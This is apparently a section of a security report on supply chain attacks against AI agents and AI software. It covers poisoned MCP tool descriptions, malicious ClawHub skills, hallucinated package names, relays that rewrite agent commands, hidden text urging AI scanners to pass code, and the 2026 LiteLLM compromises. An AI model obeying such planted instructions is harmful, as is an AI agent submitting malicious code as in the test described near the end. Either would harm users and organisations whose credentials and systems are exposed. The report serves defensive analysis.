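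In tool poisoning, a tool's description contains added instructions meant to influence the model. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) cites an April 2025 notice about this attack by the security firm Invariant Labs. In a variant called tool shadowing, one tool's description changes how the model uses another, so the malicious tool never has to run. A supplier can also change a description after the user has approved the tool. These attacks don't always work, because a model may ignore the added instructions. But the server that provides the tool also runs ordinary code, which can do harm regardless of how the model responds to the description.

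The damage depends on the agent's permissions. An agent with one tool for reading orders and another for sending email can email an order to a stranger, which neither tool could do alone. If the agent can also issue refunds, a poisoned tool description can cost the retailer money. Requiring a person to approve large refunds would limit that loss even if the model followed the poisoned description. Skills for OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own computers, have no such limit by default. Unit 42 writes that nothing isolates a skill from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can use the agent's files, command line and logged-in accounts.

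### The server that copied emails

The security firm Koi described postmark-mcp as the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Postmark delivers email for other businesses. Someone copied the code of its official MCP server from GitHub and published it on npm under the same name. The first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 had one extra line that added a hidden recipient to every email, so the attack did not need to deceive a model. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025.

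From then on, an agent that used the tool to send a password reset or an invoice also sent a copy to the attacker. This was invisible to the model because the server's code added the attacker's address after the model made its request, and the tool reported success as usual. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its server on npm. After Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package without replying, but that did not remove copies already installed.

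The number of victims is uncertain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and estimated that 300 organisations were losing between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. Koi called this a guess, and counted every active download as a separate organisation. ThaiCERT gives a total of just over 1,643 downloads. If that is right, the package cannot have had 1,500 downloads a week for long, and the total may include many downloads of the 15 harmless versions.

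### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills. In early 2026 Koi audited all 2,857 skills on it and found 341 malicious ones. An OpenClaw agent helped with the analysis, and the researcher Oren Yomtov confirmed each finding.

One campaign accounted for 335 of the 341 malicious skills. Their documentation listed another program to install before using the skill. On macOS it was Atomic Stealer, which takes passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. On Windows it was a keylogger. Three more skills used a similar trick with a fake login tool. Two others could search a betting market, but each search also ran a hidden command that gave the attacker control of the computer. The last one posed as a weather tool and sent the attacker the agent's configuration file, which can contain its passwords.

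The search and weather skills caused damage during normal use. The main campaign also needed someone to install the extra program, either a person or an agent with enough freedom to install it unasked. Like the fake privacy filter on Hugging Face, the campaign exploited the habit of following setup instructions.

By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills, more than double its earlier count. ClawHub had meanwhile grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share fell from 11.9% to about 7.7%. Other firms measured different things. According to Unit 42, Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks. The Next Web reports that Snyk found security flaws in 36% of skills, but a flaw may be accidental. None of these figures measures how many people lost data.

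A checksum can confirm that a skill has not changed since someone approved it, but not that its instructions are safe. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about shared registries, where one bad entry can spread to every agent that installs community skills automatically. Another model can check the instructions, but a malicious skill can also contain instructions aimed at that model. Yang and colleagues therefore designed their scanner to treat everything it examines as untrusted.

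### Project instruction files

A coding agent's software loads an instruction file from the project's folder at the start of each session, with no installation needed. Anyone who can change the file can change how the agent behaves for everybody working on the project, including which packages it chooses and which tests it skips. Reviewers may overlook such a change because it looks like documentation.

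Traefik, a company that sells software for controlling network traffic, argues that every file an agent reads is a potential instruction, and a model might indeed obey text in any of them. But an attacker who alters a file that the agent's software presents as the project's own rules doesn't have to persuade the model to treat it as instructions, as they would with a shared document that the agent happens to open. There is no well-known audit of these rules files comparable to Koi's audit of skills, so the scale of any abuse is less clear than the mechanism.

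### Package names that models invent

Agents also choose upstream assets for their users. A coding agent may recall a package name from training, and sometimes no such package exists. If an attacker registers that name, the next developer or agent to install the package gets the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. It resembles dependency confusion, except that the name comes from a model's error and the attacker does not need any private information.

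In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how often models invent package names. They gave 16 models programming questions from Stack Overflow and tasks based on the descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They took package names from the installation commands in the answers, and also asked each model which packages its code required. Of the 2.23 million names collected, 440,445 (19.7%) were missing from PyPI and npm, including 205,474 distinct names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

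An invented name is more useful to an attacker if it recurs. Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can therefore find recurring names with little effort by querying a model that the victims also use. However, the test repeated identical prompts, and developers rarely word a question in exactly the same way.

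Newer commercial models name nonexistent packages about as often as the best commercial models of 2024, and leading open models now do so about as often as leading commercial ones. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages named did not exist. These rates are about a fifth lower than those in earlier versions of the study, mainly because the earlier versions counted some correct code as wrong when the name used to load a Python package differed from the name used to install it.

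All five models generated the same 104 nonexistent package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of several AI companies. Registries already block some of these names. PyPI's security team said that 41 names on an earlier, longer list were available to register.

Smaller models can produce false names much more often. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and found false-name rates of 0 to 10% for routine requests and 40 to 73% for prompts designed to elicit false names. The higher range illustrates the risk from badly worded or manipulated requests and is a poor guide to everyday use.

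So far few people seem to have exploited these errors. Churilov checked the registries in November 2026 and found that 25 of 2,282 invented names (1.1%) had acquired a package within about six months. One of the 25 contained malware that npm later removed, and the contents of most of the others are unknown. If registered names came up as often as the rest, a model that invents 4.5% of its package names would suggest one of them about

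0.045 × 0.011 ≈ 0.0005,

or once in every 2,000 mentions. An attacker would choose the commonest names and do better than that. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had once belonged to malicious packages, which the registries had since taken down.

Churilov's list of shared names had been public by accident for most of that time, which allowed a test of whether publication attracts attackers. Somebody registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group. The comparison could only have detected a very large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

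There is some evidence that people would install a package whose name a model had invented. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes how the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models often invented, and counted 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of those downloads may have come from automated systems, and the count doesn't show how many people were following a model's advice.

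### PromptMink

In a campaign ReversingLabs named PromptMink, attackers wrote packages for AI agents to find. On 28 February 2026, a change to the code of a cryptocurrency-trading agent added a package presented as a data validation tool. The package stole secrets from the computer it ran on and gave the attackers access to users' wallets. The change listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. ReversingLabs linked the campaign to Famous Chollima, a North Korean hacking group.

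The attackers published useful-looking tools for cryptocurrency developers that contained no malware but depended on other packages that carried out the theft. This let them replace a malicious package without damaging the visible tool's reputation. A person or agent who inspected only the tool would have found nothing wrong. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the malicious package in the trading agent dated from October 2025 and was itself a dependency of another package. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* reports that the researchers tracked more than 60 packages and 300 versions over seven months. Later versions copied whole project folders and left the attackers a way to log in again.

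ReversingLabs believes that attackers increasingly shape packages to appeal to coding assistants, and a summary on daily.dev describes package documentation written with language models in mind. This is plausible, since an agent choosing between two similar packages has little information besides their descriptions. The February change shows that an assistant helped add the package, but it doesn't show that the documentation influenced the choice, because the developer may have asked for that package by name. A fair test would offer agents the same package with plain and with tailored documentation and compare how often they chose it.

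Reddy (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* that Google found suspected North Korean hackers abusing victims' coding assistants in several break-ins at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe.

### Relays that read and rewrite

People use relays because they are cheaper, combine many models in one account, or offer models that are unavailable in their region. A relay can read everything the agent sends, including source code and any passwords in it, and can change the model's responses.

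Encryption does not prevent this. TLS, the encryption that secure websites use, protects a message only between the two ends of a connection. When a user enters a relay's address in the agent's settings, the relay becomes one of those ends. It decrypts the request and forwards it to the AI company over a second encrypted connection, then does the same in reverse with the answer, so it can read both. Stricter checks on the relay's identity would only confirm that the user had reached the relay they chose. That relay may pass the request to other relays that the user cannot see.

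Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, bought access to 28 relays from online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley (2026) describes their method in detail in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*. The researchers ran a coding agent through each relay in an isolated environment, carried out every command the relay returned and watched the effects. They also let the relays see planted credentials, whose only purpose is to reveal when someone uses them.

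| Behaviour | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into the agent's commands | 1 | 8 |
| Hid this behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

One relay did nothing malicious during the first 50 requests. Another altered commands only when the agent appeared to be running them without asking for approval, and only in projects written in two particular programming languages. A short test would have missed both, so nine is a minimum count of the malicious relays. A relay that only copies passwords for later use leaves no sign in its answers, so the researchers could detect such theft only when someone used the credentials they had planted. The wallet held less than $50.

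An honest relay can also forward traffic to a hostile one. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected relays as decoys, and other people's traffic soon passed through them. This traffic included 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so a malicious relay operator could have changed what ran on the users' machines.

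Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested whether four coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, would notice if a model's answers were altered on their way to the agent. They used 400 malicious changes. Some replaced the whole answer. Others added a command and left the rest of the answer intact, or rewrote the explanation to match. Without extra protection, none of the agents stopped any of the attacks. Lists of permitted commands, and a second model that reviewed each answer, helped only partly. The agents had no original to compare with, because no major AI company signed its models' commands when Liu and colleagues did their study.

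A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 relays that sold access to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and confirmed no malicious additions in 3,332 answers to requests for code and setup advice. This result is compatible with the earlier one. If 2.1% of relays tamper with commands, as in the earlier sample, a random sample of 20 has about a 65% chance (0.979²⁰) of including none that do. The relays also came from different markets, with Liu and colleagues drawing mostly on Chinese-language shops and communities, and Wu and colleagues requiring an English website and payment by card or PayPal. Wu and colleagues also sent single requests, with no working agent or credentials to steal, which might not have set off a hidden trigger.

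Wu and colleagues found other problems. In the first round of tests, four relays returned tool calls even though the request had forbidden them, but none did so in the second. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request, and at least one charged for the extra tokens. The relays could have added hidden instructions or overstated the count to inflate the bill. Customers cannot tell which, because they cannot see what the relay sent on.

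A company that runs its own relay avoids the risk of a dishonest operator, but an attacker can still turn the relay against it by corrupting the relay's software, as happened to LiteLLM in March 2026.

### Where prompt injection ends

An agent may obey the same hostile instruction whether it appears in a tool's description or on a web page. The description belongs to the supply chain because the operator chose the tool as a lasting part of the system, while a page that the agent opens once does not. *A Systematic Survey* makes a similar distinction by classing supply chain attacks on agents as persistent. The operator can stop an attack through a tool's description by removing the tool, but can only defend against hostile pages by filtering what the agent reads and limiting what it may do.

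An attack through a remote MCP server is harder to classify. The retailer connects to the server once, but the server can send a new tool description whenever the agent reconnects, and could send a malicious one to one customer on one day. Although the attack may last no longer than a visit to a web page, it is still a supply chain attack because the retailer has agreed in advance to accept whatever the server sends.

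Some agents save notes for later sessions, so reading a hostile page once can have a lasting effect. If the page causes a retailer's agent to save a false rule about refunds, every later session starts with that rule, although nobody at the retailer chose to rely on the page. A hostile page might also cause an agent to install a malicious skill, in which case the attack begins as prompt injection and continues through the supply chain.

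How to classify an instruction file depends on whose project it is in. In the retailer's own code, the file is an asset that the retailer keeps and uses over time, but in a stranger's project that the agent opens once to review, it is more like a hostile web page.

Tampering by a relay is easier to distinguish from prompt injection. Fu and colleagues point out that the model may behave as its maker intended, because the relay changes the answer after the model produces it. Training a model to resist hostile instructions therefore does not protect against this tampering.

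The same package can carry a prompt injection aimed at an AI scanner and be a corrupted dependency for the company that installs it. The Insider's *Amazon связала взломы популярных библиотек с открытым кодом с конкретной северокорейской группировкой* reports that Amazon's threat researchers expect attackers to hide text in packages instructing AI scanners to pass the code as safe. The scanner reads the file containing that text once, and the company then installs the package because the scanner approved it.

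## Compromised software packages in AI systems, 2022 to 2026

Most of what surrounds a model is ordinary software, including the relay that a company runs for itself. Attackers have corrupted software packages of this kind since at least 2022, mostly to get the passwords and keys stored near the model or the computing power it runs on.

### PyTorch and Ultralytics

PyTorch's developers publish a daily test version, known as the nightly build. In December 2022 it depended on torchtriton, a package they kept in their own registry. Someone uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, the public package registry, and Python's standard installer, pip, fetched that one instead. This type of attack is called dependency confusion. For five days, people who installed the nightly build on Linux also received a program that copied files from their home folders, including SSH keys, which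 are used to log in to servers. A person who claimed responsibility called it research, but a harmless test would not have required copying private keys. The stable version of PyTorch was unaffected.

Ultralytics publishes YOLO, a popular family of models for finding objects in pictures. In December 2024, attackers manipulated the release pipeline of its Python package so that new versions included a cryptocurrency miner, which used victims' processors to earn money for the attackers. After the developers withdrew those versions, the attackers published two more with an old, unrevoked publishing token, a secret code that lets software upload a release without a person logging in. PyPI later analysed the attack.

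Both packages were AI software, but the attackers did not target the models. The Ultralytics attackers may have chosen the package partly because people who run image models tend to have powerful computers.

### What LiteLLM does

AI companies expect requests in different formats, and each issues its own keys to identify paying customers. LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets developers write every request in one format and send it to any of these companies. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* put LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month in early 2026.

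Suppose the retailer uses one company's model to talk to customers and another's to sort incoming email. If it put both keys in every program that needs them, an attacker could steal them from any of those programs. The retailer can instead run LiteLLM as a proxy, a relay that keeps the companies' keys in a database and gives each program a more limited key. This is sensible practice because the retailer can cap spending or cut off one program without affecting the rest. However, it also puts the most valuable keys in one place, often on a server that can reach the retailer's cloud accounts and databases as well.

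Kiran Raj, a researcher at the security firm Endor Labs, told ITPro that the attackers deliberately chose tools that run where there are many credentials to steal.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a scanner from Aqua Security that searches software for known flaws. Many release pipelines run it automatically. In late February, attackers stole credentials from the Trivy project. Its developers disclosed the theft on 1 March and then replaced the credentials, but the security firm Mondoo (2026) notes that they did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. For a few days, an attacker with an old credential that still worked could have used it to steal the new ones. Aqua Security (2026) describes the early containment as incomplete.

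On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's pipelines. A tag is a label for one version of the code, and whoever controls the project can point it to different code. A pipeline set to use a version its owners had used safely for months could therefore receive the attackers' program. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned that people could also have downloaded malicious Trivy images from Docker's registry over more than three days.

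LiteLLM's pipeline installed the scanner Trivy to check LiteLLM for flaws. According to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026), the corrupted scanner could read the pipeline's working environment, including LiteLLM's PyPI publishing tokens. With these tokens, TeamPCP, a criminal group that had emerged in late 2025, could publish as LiteLLM.

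On 24 March the group uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI without using LiteLLM's pipeline or changing its public source code. The first, 1.82.7, ran its malware when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy component. The second, 1.82.8, added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malware could run even if no program used LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware looked for cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and access codes for Kubernetes, a system that manages groups of servers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address made to look like LiteLLM's own.

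A mistake in the startup file made it launch a second Python program, which ran the same file and launched a third, and so on. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) records that one engineer's laptop slowed severely under about 11,000 processes. That morning, a code editor had restarted an MCP server that depended on LiteLLM, and the server's installer automatically fetched the newest version six minutes after the attackers uploaded it.

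The engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to investigate. It first concluded that the suspicious commands were a normal way for developer tools to run Python, and suggested that one of its own sessions was stuck in a loop. The engineer kept pressing it to look, and it found the malicious file 27 minutes after the investigation began. The attackers' error contributed a good deal to the discovery, because without the crash it caused, the laptop would have kept working normally after the keys were stolen.

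### How long the March versions were available

Published accounts give very different exposure times.

| Account | Availability on 24 March (UTC) | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | From 10:39 for about 40 minutes, with a warning to anyone who installed before 16:00 | Not given |
| FutureSearch, a day later | 10:39 to 11:25, or 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| FutureSearch, the engineer's own record | Still available at 11:58 | Not given |
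| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

The 46-minute figure comes from FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, but the record of FutureSearch's own engineer contradicts it. At 11:58 the engineer downloaded a fresh copy from PyPI in an isolated environment and found the malicious file inside.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the most reliable figure, since PyPI runs the registry and quarantined the files. Its times also match the engineer's. PyPI received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, which is 11:58 if counted from the first malicious version at 10:39. The engineer wrote to PyPI's security team at 11:58. On the same count, the quarantine would have come at about 13:11. The download counts are also compatible, since FutureSearch's averages about 1,020 a minute over 46 minutes and PyPI's about 780 a minute over the whole period.

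Many later reports still repeat the 40-minute figure. A retailer that relied on it and had rebuilt its assistant at noon would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

People and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. PyPI concluded that 40 to 50% of installations at the time were set to use the latest version instead of a fixed one, a rough counterpart to the share *u* in the earlier cost model. FutureSearch also found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, 88% of which had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions. Anyone who newly installed one of those packages could have received the malware without knowing that LiteLLM was involved. LiteLLM's official container image was safe because it used fixed versions of its dependencies.

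### Files, companies and victims

In August 2026 the security firm Hudson Rock obtained an archive of 433,909 files (153 gigabytes) stolen in the March attack. Many were pipeline dumps containing the secrets that a build had in memory or in its settings while it ran. Hudson Rock linked 118,829 of these dumps to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Nvidia, Samsung and Salesforce. Help Net Security reports that the archive contained cloud keys, passwords for other business services and keys for AI companies. Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, confirmed with several affected organisations that the data was real.

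CloudSEK, another security firm, used a separate collection of about 434,000 stolen files to estimate that roughly 2,500 organisations might have lost secrets. The firm does not claim that malicious code ran in every pipeline it identified, and its *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026) states that "Reconstructed exposure is not the same as confirmed compromise". News outlets presented the figure as a count of victims, as in SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), although the article itself repeats the firm's caution.

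CloudSEK also reports about 434,000 potentially exposed pipelines, but this is the number of files in its collection. One pipeline could have produced many files, since version 1.82.8 ran again whenever Python started. That would explain why the thieves had more than 400,000 files when PyPI counted 119,000 downloads, though some files may also have come from other attacks in the same campaign.

Tracing a file to its owner is hard. In one dump, a developer's email address pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server names pointed to a subsidiary, AdsWizz. Other files contain working passwords but nothing that identifies the company they belong to. The list of 2,488 domains may therefore include organisations that lost little and omit others that lost a lot.

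### Mercor

Mercor was the first organisation to confirm publicly that the LiteLLM attack had led to a breach, according to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes of data from Mercor, including 939 gigabytes of source code. Mercor confirmed the breach but not this claim, and its spokesperson did not immediately respond when The Record asked about it. According to reports that Fortune described as unconfirmed, the intruders also copied customers' datasets and details of the customers' secret projects.

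Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), which cites reporting by WIRED. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. The companies had reason to worry about their training methods as well as personal data, because a competitor can learn which abilities a developer is trying to improve, and how, from the tasks it gives experts and the standards it uses to grade their answers.

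None of these reports describes changes to the training data. A breach like this could still lead to poisoning, since an intruder who can copy a dataset can sometimes edit it too. In fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, a few dozen altered examples were enough. Mercor's customers would need trustworthy earlier copies of the data to rule out poisoning.

Meta could be affected without installing either Trivy or LiteLLM, because a supplier that held its data used LiteLLM, and LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to check their code.

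### The worm of May 2026

After March, TeamPCP used a worm, malware that could repeat this sequence and spread without further help from its author. When a developer installs an infected package, the worm searches the computer for publishing tokens and uses them to release infected versions of the developer's own packages, which spread it to the people who install them.

Suppose each infected package infects *r* others before a registry removes it. Starting from one package, round *k* then infects about *r*ᵏ more. If *r* is 3, an invented figure, the fifth round alone infects 243 packages. The outbreak dies out if *r* is below 1. Making the tokens used to publish packages expire within minutes should reduce *r*, because a thief has to use them at once. Short-lived tokens hinder a worm less than a human attacker, because a worm can use a stolen token within seconds.

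An earlier worm called Shai-Hulud spread through more than 180 npm packages in September 2025. Some reports blamed TeamPCP for it too. Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido rejects this in Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026). He says that the group cloned the worm and that nobody knows who wrote the original. The clone became known as Mini Shai-Hulud.

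On 11 May 2026 Aikido found malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One of the PyPI packages was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, which Python programs use to send requests to the French company Mistral AI's models. The malware ran as soon as a program loaded the package. The package contains no model weights, so infecting it did not alter Mistral's models, but a program that uses it normally holds a key to the customer's Mistral account.

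LiteLLM (2026) announced that this attack had not affected its product. LiteLLM offers access to Mistral's models, but it contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs the mistralai package. Two products that do much the same job can therefore have very different exposure, and a list of the AI companies they connect to would not show the difference.

The campaign also allegedly targeted TanStack, which makes widely used libraries for building websites. These libraries are not AI components, but an AI assistant may depend on them through the web page where customers talk to it.

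Paganini (2026), in *FBI*, reports that the worm also infected the computers of two OpenAI employees. The main danger to OpenAI was that these computers might have held credentials for its code or release pipelines. No model is known to have been changed this way, which would have required the attackers to find a credential that gave access to weights or training data and use it before OpenAI revoked it.

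### LiteLLM again, October 2026

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. It adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which gives a named pipeline a short-lived token for each release, so there is no permanent token to steal. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists other changes, including signed container images and a rule that only one account, tied to a particular laptop in the office, could publish a release. These measures blocked the route that TeamPCP had used. FutureSearch had pointed out in March that an attacker facing Trusted Publishers would have to compromise the pipeline itself, and an attacker did so in October.

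On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal platform on which the company ran AI agents. The team soon noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key. Attackers later used it to steal GitHub tokens, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), which draws on LiteLLM's own analysis.

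On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the key to enter the agent platform and found a GitHub token that let agents propose changes to LiteLLM's code. Proposing changes requires few permissions, but this token belonged to the organisation's owner and nobody had restricted it, so it gave full control over every LiteLLM repository. That evening the attacker used it to run jobs in LiteLLM's pipelines that revealed two engineers' tokens, then deleted the records of those jobs.

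After waiting eleven days, the attacker switched off the rules protecting LiteLLM's code on 21 October and changed the pipeline to take its source from a lookalike repository, whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen. Releases still needed approval, but earlier that week LiteLLM had temporarily relaxed the rule about the office laptop to publish fixes faster, so any engineer could now start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

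LiteLLM's pipeline then built, signed and published version 1.107.0 containing malware. The signatures were valid because the pipeline had made them, and LiteLLM has since changed how it signs its releases.

Some early reports explain the theft differently. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reported LiteLLM's first theory, that the attacker had found the tokens in the logs of an internal server, where Claude Code had accidentally written them. LiteLLM later said that some of its early updates were wrong and published the account with the leaked key as its definitive version.

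A researcher at the security firm Upwind reported the malicious LiteLLM release 27 minutes after it appeared, compared with 79 minutes in March. PyPI quarantined it after 1 hour and 44 minutes, but infected container images remained available for about another hour. Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, estimated that the release was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Wiz took the figure from ClickPy, which tracks PyPI downloads, according to *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

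The security firm Socket put LiteLLM's normal downloads at about 23 million a week, or roughly 2,280 a minute. At that rate, there would be about 237,000 downloads in 104 minutes, so roughly 21% of installations fetched the malicious version, about half the share in March. More users may have pinned their versions after the first attack. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sources, count downloads rather than people, and one week's traffic may not resemble another's.

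### Stolen access to models

The October malware also ran every time Python started. It looked for cloud credentials and SSH keys, as the March versions had, and also for browser logins, cookies, and the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. It tried to copy the AI companies' keys from the database of any LiteLLM proxy it reached, which is where the retailer would keep both its keys. LiteLLM adds that the malware installed tools for running further commands remotely, so the attacker might still have had access after the package was removed.

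Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models each account could use. Wiz recognised this as preparation for LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI models on someone else's account and leave the owner with the bill. These tests are better evidence of harm than the download count, because they show that the malware had collected real credentials and somebody was using them. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

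In March, access to models was one of many things attackers stole, but by October the malware had separate routines for stealing it. The change makes commercial sense because running a strong model is expensive and a stolen key works immediately. A thief can use the model for fraud or hacking, or sell the access, without learning anything about the company that owned the key.

### The people behind the attacks

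The October attacker remains unidentified. On 26 August 2026, Australian police, working with the FBI, arrested two alleged members of TeamPCP, men aged 21 and 23, near Perth. Martin (2026) reports in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* that they face 14 charges between them and that police describe them as "principal participants" who received payment in cryptocurrency. The charges are allegations, and police had not ruled out more arrests.

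The police estimated that the whole campaign had hit more than 1,000 organisations and stolen more than 500,000 credentials, and that repairs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CloudSEK's count of 2,500 organisations for LiteLLM alone is much higher, although the police figure is only a minimum. The difference is another reason not to treat reconstructed exposure as a list of victims.

TeamPCP appears to have been motivated mainly by money. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), a public warning issued on 2 July, says the group extorted its victims, published their names on a website and threatened to release their data. The group also worked with other criminals. Lapsus$, which claimed to have Mercor's files, may have got them through such a partnership, but nobody has shown how it got them. The FBI told organisations to treat stolen credentials as a lasting risk, because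 the group's partners were likely to use them long after the first break-in.

Eriksen described TeamPCP as hard to classify because it was not a government operation, an ordinary criminal gang or a purely ideological group. He considered it "not especially sophisticated" but quick to use other people's published methods. The runaway startup file fits that description. Unlike the SolarWinds intruders, who chose their victims carefully, TeamPCP collected whatever each infected machine had and sorted through it later. Credential sellers can profit from almost any victim, so they have less reason to be selective or to stay hidden for long.

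This may also explain why none of these attacks is known to have changed a model's weights, training data or answers. A LiteLLM proxy handles every question and answer, so malware inside it could have rewritten the agent's commands, as some dishonest relays do. But an attacker can sell a stolen key the same afternoon, while profiting from a rewritten answer requires understanding what the victim uses the model for and waiting for the right request.

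The evidence on this point is incomplete because investigators mostly studied what the malware was programmed to steal, and the October version let its operators send new instructions later. Some victims may not know they had LiteLLM installed. If an intruder had used a stolen key to edit a company's fine-tuning dataset, the company would probably discover the change only if it noticed its model behaving oddly.

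Some future attackers may be AI agents. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent submitted malicious code to a real software project.

In its warning, the FBI recommends that organisations refuse any package version less than about seven days old, and PyPI suggests three days as a possible setting. Either delay would have protected a retailer from both LiteLLM attacks, since PyPI removed the malicious versions within three hours. Waiting also postpones urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises making exceptions for them. A delay is useful only if somebody examines new releases in the meantime. An engineer examined the March release after their laptop crashed, and a security researcher reported the October release less than half an hour after it came out. Having security researchers check releases is the better arrangement if more companies are going to wait.

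## What signatures, inventories and isolation can establish

The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 had valid signatures, like the infected Orion updates, so a customer who checked the signatures would still have installed it.

### What each check confirms

A checksum confirms that a file matches the one its publisher listed, but the Australian Signals Directorate warns that it does not detect changes made before publication. The malicious LiteLLM files of March would therefore have matched their checksums on PyPI. A checksum is more useful to a customer who recorded it earlier from a version known to be good, because any later substitution then causes a mismatch.

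A signature identifies who released a file. A provenance attestation also identifies which pipeline built it and from which source code. In March, attackers used stolen publishing tokens to release malicious versions of LiteLLM and, according to PyPI (2026), of another package, telnyx. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, points out that anyone who audited only LiteLLM's public source code would have seen nothing. Requiring an attestation from LiteLLM's own pipeline would have blocked the malicious files, because the attackers never ran that pipeline. But LiteLLM provided no such attestation, and after the attack it still listed build provenance among its plans.

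In October the attacker did run the pipeline, but the build record revealed more than the signatures did. According to Help Net Security, the container image's record listed its source as the lookalike repository, Berri-AI/litellm. Software that compared this with the real name, BerriAI/litellm, would have rejected the image, though a person could easily have missed the extra hyphen. But an attacker who controls a pipeline may also be able to falsify its records. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that a compromised pipeline can insert malicious code and still produce valid signatures. They give the March attack as their example, but their description fits the October attack much better.

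The worm of May 2026 raises the same problem on a larger scale. LiteLLM notes that Mistral AI never released version 2.4.6 of its package, so checking the upload against Mistral's list of releases would have exposed it. Attestations are less reliable against a worm. A worm that has only a stolen publishing token cannot produce an attestation from the victim's pipeline, but one running inside the pipeline can get the same attestation for a malicious package as a legitimate release would have.

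An inventory, usually called a bill of materials, lists what a product contains and is most useful when someone announces that a package is malicious. In May LiteLLM could rule out exposure because its product did not include Mistral's package. Without such a list, a retailer would have to search every machine. In October that search was itself risky because, as TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* explains, starting Python or its installer, pip, to examine a suspect installation also started the malware. Checking a list stored elsewhere would have avoided this risk.

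An inventory contains only the components its author knew about, and it cannot show that they are harmless. The retailer's inventory might correctly include LiteLLM 1.107.0 for a week before anyone discovers that the version is malicious.

### LiteLLM's change of signing method

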